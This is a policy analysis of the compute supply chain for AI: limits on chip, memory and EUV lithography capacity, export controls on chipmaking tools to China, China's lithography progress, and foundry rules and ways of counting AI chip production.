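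AI companies can still get more memory by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. It is unclear how much memory this will free up. Patel expected phone sales to fall by 27 per cent in 2026, from 1.1 billion to about 800 million, while the analysts cited by CNAS expected a 13 per cent fall. Many of the lost sales would be cheap phones, which contain less memory.

Advanced packaging was the main limit in 2023, but the shortage has eased since. By spring 2026 SemiAnalysis was calling TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, "tight but easing". However, analysts reportedly cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because of a packaging shortage, and Chen found CoWoS still in short supply in September. Packaging could become the limit again if wafer and memory production grew faster than expected.

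### Three years ahead: from clean rooms to machines

Factories make processors and memory in clean rooms, where filters keep dust off the wafers. Patel calls clean rooms the biggest bottleneck in 2026 and 2027, because chipmakers have nowhere to put more machines. As new factories open, he expects the bottleneck to shift to the machines, and by 2028 or 2029 to those made by ASML.

ASML has raised its plans since Patel spoke. In July 2026 ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV machines that year. It planned to increase that capacity by 30 per cent for 2027 and was considering another 30 per cent for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* converts this to 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. Patel had expected about 80 in 2027 and, even with very aggressive expansion, only a little over 100 by the end of the decade.

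The table below starts from 275 machines, the midpoint of Patel's March count, and adds ASML's planned output, held at 110 a year after 2028. Each year's total includes only machines delivered before that year begins, because ASML needs many months to take each one apart, fly it to the customer and rebuild it.

| Year of production | EUV machines at start of year | Ceiling if all served AI | 3-nanometre wafers needed to reach it |
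|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 340 | 97 GW | 445,000 a month |
| 2029 | 535 | 153 GW | 700,000 a month |
| 2031 | 755 | 216 GW | 990,000 a month |

To reach the 2029 ceiling, chipmakers would need about four times TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity of spring 2026. If AI got only half of the machines' time, the ceiling would be about 76 GW, and chipmakers would need 350,000 wafers a month, roughly double TSMC's spring 2026 capacity. TSMC might manage that by 2029, especially if newer processes took over some of the work, so factories and machines could be about equally scarce that year.

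Orders suggest that machines will be the tighter limit. In July, ASML's chief executive said customers had already booked nearly all of its expanded EUV capacity through 2027, according to Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*. In October, ASML warned that even the planned increases would not fully meet demand (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). The warning covered both 2027 and 2028, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026). Chipmakers have little reason to order machines that cost hundreds of millions of dollars unless they expect to have space for them.

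Wei made the same point as a joke at the Phoenix ceremony. According to SETN's *沒多餘晶圓了！魏哲家點名3大設備商高層* (2026), he told customers who wanted more wafers to ask ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research, because they had not delivered enough equipment. Applied Materials and Lam Research make tools for other steps, such as depositing and etching material, so EUV machines may not be the only equipment in short supply.

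Large order books can also overstate demand. During the chip shortage that followed the pandemic, buyers ordered the same chips twice to be sure of getting enough, and manufacturers who expanded in response ended up with excess capacity. If chipmakers are likewise ordering more machines from ASML than they need, the shortage of those machines could be smaller than it looks.

### Five years ahead: the 200 GW ceiling

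Patel expected about 700 EUV machines to exist by the end of 2030. At 3.5 per gigawatt, they could support 200 GW of new AI capacity a year if they made nothing else. He treats this as an upper bound. Reaching it would take about 920,000 3-nanometre wafers and 2.8 million DRAM wafers a month, yet he says no company makes even a million wafers a month on a single process. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the data centres would cost $10 trillion a year, so funding might well limit the build-out first.

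Small changes in the assumptions move the ceiling a long way. Each line below changes Patel's 200 GW case only as described.

| Assumption | Ceiling (GW a year) |
|---|---|
| Patel's case: 700 machines, all serving AI | 200 |
| AI gets half of the machines' time | 100 |
| AI gets a quarter | 50 |
| Each machine handles 100 wafers an hour, not 75 | 267 |
| Each 3-nanometre wafer needs 25 EUV exposures, not 20 | 176 |
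| A gigawatt takes half as many 3-nanometre wafers | 276 |
| Memory and 5-nanometre wafers need half as many exposures | 258 |
| 755 machines, from ASML's newer plan | 216 |
| AI gets half, and 3-nanometre wafers need 25 exposures | 88 |
| 755 machines at 100 wafers an hour, AI gets three-quarters, and memory and 5-nanometre exposures halve | 278 |

AI's share of the machines' time makes the biggest difference. Altman has said he wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take a quarter of the AI chip output if AI got all of the machines' time and half if it got 50 per cent. That share depends more on business decisions than on engineering. CNAS reports that TSMC reserves capacity for reliable customers such as Apple even when they pay less, and Patel says TSMC would rather expand supply for ordinary processors, where it considers demand more stable, than for AI chips.

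The machines' throughput will probably rise. Patel left this out to keep his calculation simple, although he mentions that ASML is raising the power of its light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. Owners can also upgrade some older machines. ASML's revenue from servicing and upgrades rose from €2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to €2.8 billion in the second, and Gore-Langton gives €3.3 billion for the third.

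The number of exposures could fall or rise. Memory companies hope to introduce 3D DRAM around the end of the decade. It builds memory cells upward in layers and would get many more bits from each exposure. In processors, though, lithography's share of a wafer's cost has grown from 17 per cent around 2014 to about 30 per cent, which suggests that newer designs may need more exposures.

ASML's expansion changes the result little, because the machines already in use make up a large part of the total. Even if ASML kept expanding by 30 per cent a year through 2030, there would be about 865 machines and a ceiling of roughly 247 GW. Stopping all deliveries at the end of 2026 would still leave enough machines for 97 GW a year, well above what the factories can use today.

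The amount of computing per gigawatt can also change. Patel says that doubling the power used by each square millimetre of chip might improve performance by only 20 per cent. The same wafers would then need twice as many gigawatts of data centre capacity for that small gain. More efficient designs increase the computing per gigawatt, so 200 GW of chips made in 2030 should do much more computing than 200 GW of Rubin chips.

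### When companies can use something else

The calculation treats each input as essential, but companies can sometimes replace one with another. Patel's interviewer suggested going back to 7-nanometre chips, which DUV machines can make. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip, performs about 312 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, compared with a little over 1,000 trillion for the much newer B100. The interviewer thought that, because the difference was only threefold, old production lines might add another 50 or 100 GW.

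Patel thinks this comparison greatly understates the gap. Large models run on many chips at once. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips and only about 100 gigabytes a second between racks. Weaker chips have to exchange data more often. He says Nvidia's Blackwell chips can be about 20 times as fast as the previous generation, Hopper, when serving certain models at 100 tokens a second.

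However, Nvidia makes Blackwell and Hopper on the same process generation, so most of that gain must come from better design and networking. A new 7-nanometre chip could copy some of those improvements, though Patel says others depend on smaller transistors. He accepts that companies might use old production lines if they became desperate enough for computing.

Ordinary DRAM could substitute for HBM and would provide up to four times as many gigabytes per wafer, but it would supply data to processors far more slowly. One stack of the newest HBM has 2,048 connections, each making about 10 billion transfers a second, for a total of about 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary DRAM along the same length of chip edge has at most 128 connections, each making 8 billion transfers a second, for a total of 128 gigabytes a second. With a twentieth of the bandwidth, the processor would spend much of its time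 waiting for data.

Some users could accept slower answers. Patel estimates that Anthropic could cut the price of its Opus 4.6 model four- or fivefold by running it at about half the speed, even on existing hardware. He says Anthropic doesn't offer this because customers want speed. A company or country that couldn't buy HBM at all would have a much stronger reason to accept the slower speed.

### How long each shortage has lasted

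Packaging limited the build-out in 2023, power in 2024 and 2025, and chips in early 2026. Power then became the limit again at many American sites. Packaging plants, data centres and power equipment have simpler supply chains than chips, so each of those shortages led to a lot of new capacity within a year or two. AI companies also postponed the chip shortage by taking over production that had served phones and computers. Patel says there is little left to take now that Nvidia is the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix.

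If electricity is not a limit, wafers and memory would probably limit the build-out through 2027, a mix of factory space and machines in 2028 and 2029, and EUV machines after that. The later dates are much less certain, since ASML outgrew Patel's forecast within four months. If a government designs a control around the current shortage, the shortage could easily end before the rule takes effect. An EUV shortage should last longer than the others because ASML depends on specialised suppliers that expand slowly.

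## Controlling lithography machines and other chipmaking tools

Only ASML makes EUV machines, the input likely to stay scarce longest, so the governments that regulate it can restrict who buys them. The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, which gives seven years of evidence about what happens when a large country can't buy them.

### How an EUV machine prints a layer

Printing one layer with an EUV machine takes five steps:

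1. The chipmaker coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it.
2. The machine's light source releases tiny droplets of molten tin and hits each one with laser pulses. According to Patel, the early pulses spread the droplet into the right shape and the last one makes it give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. This happens 50,000 times a second, at about 200,000°C, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025).
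3. Curved mirrors gather the light and direct it. Lenses wouldn't work because glass absorbs EUV light. Air absorbs it too, so the light travels through a vacuum.
4. The light bounces off a mask, which carries the pattern for the layer, and more mirrors focus it on the wafer. The mask and the wafer sit on separate stages that sweep in opposite directions, accelerating at about nine times the force of gravity. Each sweep covers 26 by 33 millimetres, so one wafer takes dozens of sweeps.
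5. The chipmaker washes away part of the photoresist, etches the pattern into the wafer or adds new material, and coats the wafer again for a later layer.

Each pattern has to line up with the one below it to within about 3 nanometres. The errors of the parts add up, so most parts have to move accurately to within less than one nanometre.

### Why ASML can't quickly make more

ASML has 5,100 suppliers, and each of its EUV machines contains more than 100,000 components, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego. The mask stage comes from Connecticut, and the wafer stage and mirrors come from Europe.

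The mirrors illustrate the difficulty. The German company Zeiss makes them, and each one takes months. Patel estimates that a machine needs about 18, so the 65 machines ASML planned for 2026 need about 1,170 mirrors, and 110 machines a year would need nearly 2,000. He thinks that fewer than a thousand highly specialised people at Zeiss do this work, and that Zeiss can't train more quickly.

Suppliers are also cautious because the chip industry has been through many booms and busts. Patel says each company in the supply chain plans for less demand than its customers expect. ASML has since expanded its plans, which suggests that strong orders can make suppliers less cautious, but only over several years.

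### Four ways to withhold tools

A government can refuse export licences for new machines, which is most effective against a buyer that doesn't have any yet. ASML told Reuters that it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. But Low and colleagues report that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and a later ban on sales can't take those away.

A government can also stop a toolmaker from servicing machines or supplying spare parts, which affects a country's existing chip production. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), which argues for tighter controls, says the DUV machines in China need constant servicing from ASML. Output might fall gradually after a ban, because Chinese fabs have been preparing for one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), they keep older ASML machines running with third-party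 engineers and grey-market parts.

Controls on components can slow a rival toolmaker. ASML's contracts already bar its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else, and Zeiss makes the mirrors in a subsidiary that works only with ASML. Chinese DUV machines still depend on Japanese parts, so Japan could hold up their production. Photoresist may be an even better target because fabs use it up and have to keep buying more. Low and colleagues put Chinese producers' share below 1 per cent even for two older kinds of DUV photoresist.

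Finally, governments can align their rules so that a buyer refused in one country can't go to another. A Dutch refusal is enough for EUV machines, but other tools have suppliers in several countries. American companies have most of the market for deposition, etching and wafer inspection tools, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*. In Japan, Tokyo Electron also makes deposition and etching tools, and Nikon and Canon make DUV machines.

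### The law in late 2026

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan all restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China, but their rules don't match. The Dutch government blocks many advanced DUV models and limits which Chinese fabs can import the rest. One immersion model, the NXT:1980Di, is still available to some of them. (Immersion machines, the most capable DUV type, put a thin layer of water above the wafer to sharpen the image.) American toolmakers face restrictions that their Dutch and Japanese competitors don't. The United States has not substantively updated its own controls since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

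The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, is meant to make allies' export controls on chipmaking tools match American ones. The Senate text, published by the U.S. Congress, gives federal agencies 60 days to identify the tools and factories that matter. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), a draft from March, requires new American regulations within 150 days. Allies would have the same 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. After that, the United States would expand its foreign direct product rule, as Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* explains. That rule applies American export law to goods that foreign companies make with American technology.

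Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* describes two bans. The first would stop anyone from selling or servicing "chokepoint" tools anywhere in China. These are tools that China can't make for itself, such as immersion DUV machines. The second would cut off all foreign equipment, servicing and technical support to the factories of five companies: the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, the memory companies CXMT and YMTC, and Huawei.

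Defining a chokepoint by what China can't make could lead officials to lift controls too early. If they accepted a Chinese company's announcement of a working immersion machine, they might have to drop such machines from the list, even if the Chinese version was too slow or unreliable for a fab to use.

The bill was not yet law in early December. It is now tied to the annual defence bill, which Congress wants to pass before the end of the year. But Senator Ruben Gallego has said it is too broad and may have to wait, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). If Congress passed it on 31 December, allies would have until 30 May 2027.

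The Netherlands is trying to stop the MATCH Act, a U.S. chip export control bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Both outlets belong to the Chinese state, which has an interest in the dispute, but IO+ also reports the Dutch and European objections. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk.

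The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that European controls work and that "there is no leakage". But Reuters' sources say that China has built a prototype EUV machine partly with components salvaged from older ASML machines and with parts from ASML suppliers, bought second-hand. ASML may have exported the older machines legally, so an exporter could lose track of parts even while following every rule.

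The United States could probably impose controls on ASML without allied agreement, since the company depends on parts from San Diego and Connecticut. But it would then need unwilling Dutch and Japanese officials to help police servicing and second-hand parts. The Senate text itself calls a diplomatic agreement, with incentives for allies, the "best and most sustainable path to alignment".

### What a complete halt would do

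A ban on sales to one country moves machines to other buyers. A group of governments that wanted to slow AI everywhere would have to stop ASML from delivering EUV machines to anyone. Patel's March 2026 count of 250 to 300 machines, at 3.5 per gigawatt, gives:

250 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 71 GW a year

300 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 86 GW a year

If ASML had stopped deliveries that month, chipmakers could still have made roughly 70 to 85 GW of AI chips a year by using their existing machines only for AI chips. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines could supply at most 38 GW, so the halt would not have changed chip output in 2026.

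The effect would grow over time. The table compares ASML's current plans with a halt from January 2027, when there should be about 340 machines. It again assumes that the machines make only AI chips.

| Year | Ceiling on ASML's plans | Ceiling after a halt | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 97 GW | 97 GW | None |
| 2029 | 153 GW | 97 GW | 37% |
| 2031 | 216 GW | 97 GW | 55% |

Even in 2031, the halt would only slow growth in the stock of chips. If half of the machines' time went to AI chips, chipmakers could add enough of them each year to use about 49 GW, more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 needed.

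The ceiling could also rise without new machines. If ASML upgraded the existing ones from 75 wafers an hour to 100, the ceiling would rise from 97 GW to about 130 GW, so a halt would have to cover upgrades too. Governments also could not wait for the machines to wear out, because Patel's forecast assumes that those from around 2020 will still be running in 2030.

Refusing to service the machines would reduce production much sooner, but it would also cut the supply of phones, ordinary computers and every other product that needs advanced chips. Governments would probably consider that only in an emergency.

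### What China has done without EUV

China had no EUV machines when the Netherlands blocked the first sale in 2019, and it still can't make chips the way TSMC does. But it had time to stockpile DUV machines. China spent a record $49.5 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, when it accounted for 41 per cent of ASML's system sales. Its share of those sales fell to 33 per cent in 2025 and 20 per cent in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

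SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, used its DUV machines to make chips that other companies make with EUV. The light in its most capable DUV machines has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, against 13.5 for EUV. To print finer lines than that light normally allows, SMIC uses multipatterning, which builds up one layer in several rounds. In a version called self-aligned quadruple patterning, the chipmaker prints a line, coats its sides with a thin film and removes the original line, leaving the film as two thinner lines. Repeating the process on those two lines produces four.

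Every round takes machine time and adds a chance of error. TrendForce (2025) reports that wafers made with SMIC's 5-nanometre process cost up to 50 per cent more than TSMC's, and that the yield (the share of working chips) is as low as 33 per cent. With those figures, if TSMC's yield were 80 per cent, each working SMIC chip would cost about 3.6 times as much as TSMC's (1.5 × 80 ÷ 33). These numbers are only a rough guide, because TrendForce took them from a technology website that cited investor data, and the process was still in development.

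Low and colleagues still put China's most advanced production at 7 nanometres, which TSMC reached in 2018. TSMC now makes 2-nanometre chips. SMIC is expanding its Beijing plants to make more 7-nanometre chips, according to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* But that expansion depends on lithography machines that China can't yet make in quantity. Reuters' sources say the restrictions have limited Huawei's production of advanced chips.

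### How far Chinese machines have come

China is closest with immersion DUV. Aishengna, a state-owned company formed from the engineering teams of the older toolmakers SMEE and Yuliangsheng, planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported in July that Aishengna had delivered the first five, but Tom's Hardware said a few days later that they were due during 2026. ASML typically ships about 130 immersion machines a year.

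Aishengna's machine reportedly prints 28-nanometre features in one exposure and could reach 7 nanometres with multipatterning. Nobody has published its speed or accuracy. The Financial Times compared the Yuliangsheng machine that SMIC began testing in 2025 with a model ASML launched in 2008. Late deliveries of Japanese parts have limited production, so controls on components could have a large effect.

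In November 2026 SMEE said that more than 90 per cent of the key components in its lithography machines were Chinese and that the machines were going into volume production (DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026)). There is reason for caution because SMEE announced a 28-nanometre immersion machine in 2023, and Tom's Hardware found that no fab had ever used it.

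China also has a prototype EUV machine. Engineers finished it in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025, with help from former ASML employees who worked under false names. It fills almost a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but Reuters reported in December 2025 that it hadn't made a working chip. Its main weakness is the optics, because the team has struggled to get mirrors comparable to Zeiss's. The government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

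Other Chinese groups are developing light sources. A team in Harbin has reached about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 watts in ASML's production machines. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a source whose components are claimed to be 90 per cent Chinese. It produces 15 watts, and Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts mass production three to five years away. If a machine's speed were proportional to the power of its light source, one that prints 75 wafers an hour at 600 watts would print about two an hour at 15 watts.

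These announcements may be partly political. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China wants to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). The experts Jo interviewed doubt that China can build a commercially viable EUV machine within the next decade.

Low and colleagues base their forecast on how long ASML took. They expect China to use its own DUV machines for large-scale 7-nanometre production around 2035, and its own EUV machines for large-scale production of more advanced chips between 2037 and 2039. The EUV forecast adds 12 to 14 years to the date of the Shenzhen prototype, and depends heavily on which ASML machine that prototype resembles. ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, 18 years before its customers sold the first chips made with EUV. If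 the Shenzhen machine is comparable to that prototype, the same gap would put Chinese EUV production in 2043.

Patel is more optimistic about China. He expects that by 2030 it will be making entirely domestic DUV machines, perhaps about 100 a year, and will have working EUV machines that it can't yet mass-produce. These forecasts are closer than they look, because a machine is built years before a fab can run it profitably, and the later date matters more for controls on AI chips.

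China could also develop these machines faster than ASML did. It knows which designs worked, it can take apart ASML's machines, and it has hired people who built them. Low and colleagues also mention that AI could write the machines' software and simulate experiments. Their forecast dates don't account for AI's effect, which they call a large source of uncertainty. If AI speeds up engineering as much as its developers hope, dates based on ASML's history will be too late.

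### Does denial buy time or create a rival?

Supporters of the controls can point to EUV. A buyer with plenty of money, thousands of engineers and government backing has worked on EUV for about six years without making a chip. TSMC has moved several generations ahead of SMIC in that time. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* calls EUV one of the most complex engineering achievements in history, which suggests that money alone won't close the gap quickly.

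Critics argue that the controls have helped Chinese toolmakers. ASML's former chief executive Peter Wennink warned that restrictions would force China to develop the technology itself, according to Techzine's *How close is China's EUV project to eliminating ASML's monopoly?* China launched its recruitment drive for foreign chip experts in 2019, the year it lost access to EUV. Chinese fabs bought 35 per cent of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2025, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier. Naura, a Chinese maker of etching and deposition tools, is now the world's fifth-largest chip equipment company.

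The controls also gave Chinese toolmakers customers, which they had lacked. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to use a Chinese-made lithography machine in its fab. A toolmaker needs a working fab to find and fix faults in its machines, but a fab has little reason to try them while it can buy from ASML.

China would probably have wanted its own chipmaking tools even without the controls. The state backed SMEE from 2002, long before the restrictions, to make DUV machines. The controls probably made this goal more urgent and led Chinese fabs to take part.

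Denying China chipmaking tools seems to have delayed its progress where the tools are very hard to copy, but helped create competitors where copying is easier. Chinese suppliers have more than 40 per cent of the domestic market in etching and deposition tools, but only 18 per cent in lithography, mostly for older chips and packaging. This is a reason to concentrate controls on lithography machines, their optics and photoresist, and to be more careful about restricting tools that a Chinese company could match in a few years.

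Immersion DUV falls in between, which makes the MATCH Act risky. A ban on servicing would hurt SMIC's existing 7-nanometre production, but it would also give SMIC a strong reason to help Aishengna fix its machines. The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for EUV, where the controls are speeding up China's work but experts still consider mass production before 2030 highly unlikely.

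Whether the gamble is worth taking depends on when computing power will matter most. Patel thinks that a slower path to powerful AI would give China time to build a complete chip industry and perhaps overtake the West. Delaying China is very valuable if the important years come before the early 2030s, even if it creates a stronger rival later. If those years come around 2040, the United States and its allies may have used up their best leverage before they needed it.

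### Applying the five questions

If electricity were plentiful, the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines would probably limit the industry's growth from about 2030. Restricting deliveries of these machines would then reduce the amount of computing in use.

Of the five questions, the one about who holds the control has the clearest answer. ASML holds it, and can sell EUV machines only where the Dutch government allows. The obstacle is political, because Dutch ministers have resisted even a wider ban on sales to China and would be unlikely to welcome one on sales to TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

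Plentiful electricity weakens controls on chipmaking tools by making less efficient substitute chips more useful. Chips that SMIC makes with deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography and multipatterning do less computing per watt than the best foreign chips. That is a serious drawback when electricity is scarce, but a country with power to spare can compensate by running more of them.

EUV machines are easy to count because there are only a few hundred, each weighs up to 180 tons, and ASML's staff have to assemble them at the customer's fab. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments can track new production far more easily than chips already sold, because so few companies make advanced chips and the equipment for them. The older DUV machines are harder to track because banks and other owners auction them, and buyers can hide their identities by using intermediaries.

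How soon these controls take effect, and for how long, barely depends on electricity. A ban on sales takes two or three years to reduce the supply of AI chips, and for EUV machines the effect could last until the late 2030s if Low and colleagues are right. A ban on servicing would take effect sooner, though buyers would start looking for other engineers and parts as soon as governments proposed it.

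## Controlling the output of chip and memory factories

A government can reduce the supply of AI chips within months by controlling what existing factories ship, whereas a ban on chipmaking tools takes years to do so. The shorter delay is roughly the time a wafer takes to pass through a fab and a packaging plant. If electricity were plentiful, every chip held back would reduce the amount of computing in use.

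Governments can regulate which designs a fab makes and for whom, how many AI chips and HBM stacks factories produce, and which customers are supplied first in a shortage. Most existing law covers designs and customers, and much of it responds to a single failure.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

Huawei has been under a strict American export ban since 2020. In 2023 and 2024, a Chinese design company called Sophgo ordered about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC as if they were for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. John Moolenaar (2026), who chairs the House Select Committee on China, described the scheme in a letter to the Commerce Department.

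No inspector caught it. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, opened one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC then informed the American and Taiwanese governments and stopped shipping to Sophgo, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*

By then Huawei had a large stockpile. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* cites officials who told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them. For comparison, CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that Huawei would make 1.9 million Ascend processors in 2024 and 2025 combined. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights was still finding TSMC dies in the newer Ascend 910C a year after the discovery.

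TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, according to Reuters sources cited in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025). That would be about twice the value of Sophgo's orders. Moolenaar still called the penalty "potential" in his August 2026 letter.

### American checks on foundry customers

A foundry is a factory that makes chips other companies design. Until 2025, under American rules, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Customers could avoid suspicion by ordering a chip with slightly fewer transistors or misstating its performance. They could also have another company package several dies into a much more powerful chip.

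The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the starting assumption in January 2025. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), known as the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, a foundry must presume that any processor made at 16 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip. The foundry could overcome that presumption in three ways:

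1. The designer is on a list of 33 approved companies, such as Nvidia and Apple, or is an "authorized" designer. Authorized designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain other countries, have no Chinese parent, and agree to give the foundry information for BIS.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that it has fewer than a set number of transistors, normally 30 billion.
3. One of 24 approved packaging companies confirms the same thing.

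The foundry knows which process it used, and the packager can find out how many transistors the finished chip has, so neither has to trust the customer's description. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, far above the limit.

The rule's legal status then became unclear. It relied on a worldwide licence requirement from another January 2025 regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 BIS announced it would not enforce that regulation. Moolenaar worried that foundries would think the customer checks had lapsed too, although he believed TSMC was still carrying them out.

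BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 but kept the presumption about advanced chips. It also removed the second and third ways around that presumption for many designers. According to the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times, these are designers located in, or owned from, China, Russia and other countries of concern, and designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from setting up shell firms in South-East Asia and splitting a large chip into pieces that each fell below the transistor limit.

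TSMC reacted within days by telling staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had an American licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Affected customers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometre chips, but without HBM or advanced packaging. Some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the day the rule took effect.

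A front company in a country the new rule doesn't single out could still try to deceive a foundry. TSMC's guidance therefore calls for closer checks on customers' major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through Taiwan, Europe, Japan or the United States. These checks depend on accurate ownership records.

### Rules for foreign factories and for HBM

TSMC follows these American rules in Taiwan because of the foreign direct product rule. BIS has applied a version of it to advanced AI chips since October 2022. The rule covers a foreign-made chip even if the chip's only link to American technology is a major component of the plant that made it. Advanced fabs depend on American tools, so their chips fall under the rule. The November 2026 regulation kept the rule's worldwide scope, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU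 Remote Access* (2026).

This can give Washington a say in transactions between two other countries. In October 2026, *Malaysian chip designers eye new business through Japanese foundry Rapidus* (Tan, 2026) reported that Malaysian and Singaporean designers had joined the 2-nanometre programme of Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker. A month later, BIS made it harder for designers in both countries to use any advanced foundry without American approval.

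The rule no longer applies to a factory that removes American technology. CSIS reports that Huawei plans to remove it from its entire supply chain, including chip design software. That software is especially hard to replace because Huawei would have to write most of it from scratch.

In December 2024, BIS restricted sales of certain HBM to China and other countries of concern and added foreign direct product rules for chipmaking tools (Cleary Gottlieb, *BIS further restricts exports of artificial intelligence and advanced chips to China*, 2025). These controls were still in force in December 2026. The HBM that TechInsights found in the Ascend 910C was an older type and may have come from stock that Huawei built up before the restrictions.

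CNAS wants to replace the current blacklist with a whitelist, under which memory companies could sell HBM only to approved chip designers. This would be practical because only a handful of companies need HBM that isn't already attached to a processor. Under a blacklist, a front company can buy HBM until someone discovers who is behind it. A whitelist would make this harder by requiring approval before any purchase.

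### Where to count the chips

A government can't learn from controls on customers how many AI chips the world is making. As Barnett argues, new production is easier to track than chips already sold, partly because those may be in secret military data centres or have reached their owners through smugglers who kept no records. Barnett warns that production would become much harder to track if it spread to more companies, and also raises the more speculative possibility of a new manufacturing method that doesn't need giant fabs.

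A register of new chips would soon cover much of the world's AI computing capacity. If capacity kept growing at its 2025 rate, the register would include two-thirds of it after a year, though slower growth would reduce that share.

Inspectors could count logic wafers, HBM stacks or packaged chips.

| | Logic wafers | HBM | Advanced packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies | Three outside China: TSMC, with about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, Samsung and Intel | Three: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | TSMC dominates; BIS has approved 24 companies for packaging and testing of various kinds |
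| Main jurisdictions | Taiwan, South Korea and the United States; China for SMIC | South Korea and the United States | Taiwan, South Korea and the United States; China for its own packagers |
| Switching to other products | Easy: the same lines make phone and computer processors | Easy for DRAM wafers, hard for finished HBM stacks | Harder for specialised lines, but companies can add new ones fairly quickly |

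Wafer counts alone are a poor measure of AI chip production because a fab can switch a line from phone chips to AI chips without changing the total. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are a better measure because they have few other uses, but a designer can avoid HBM by accepting slower memory. The packaging plant is the first place where complete AI chips can be counted.

Checking memory companies' reports against those of packaging plants would be more reliable than using either alone. Suppose memory companies report sending 8 million HBM stacks to a packaging plant, and each AI chip uses eight. The plant should produce about a million chips, minus any it breaks. If it reports only 900,000 and can't show inspectors the scrap, they know to look for another 100,000 chips.

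Small errors in counting wafers matter at this scale. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines were making about 2 million wafers a year in spring 2026. By Patel's figures, 1 per cent of them would be enough for about 360 megawatts of servers, nearly half the Abilene site. But anyone who diverted them would also need about 60,000 DRAM wafers, and would have to hide those from the people counting memory.

### From partial reports to a full register

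Since May 2025, foundries have had to send BIS quarterly reports on the advanced chips they make for authorized designers, including the designer, the product and the quantity sold. The reports leave out approved designers, such as Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, so BIS gets these figures for smaller companies but not for those that design most of the world's AI chips. Under the 2025 rule, BIS may impose reporting requirements on approved companies that raise security concerns. Extending the reports to all approved designers would be the simplest way to start counting production.

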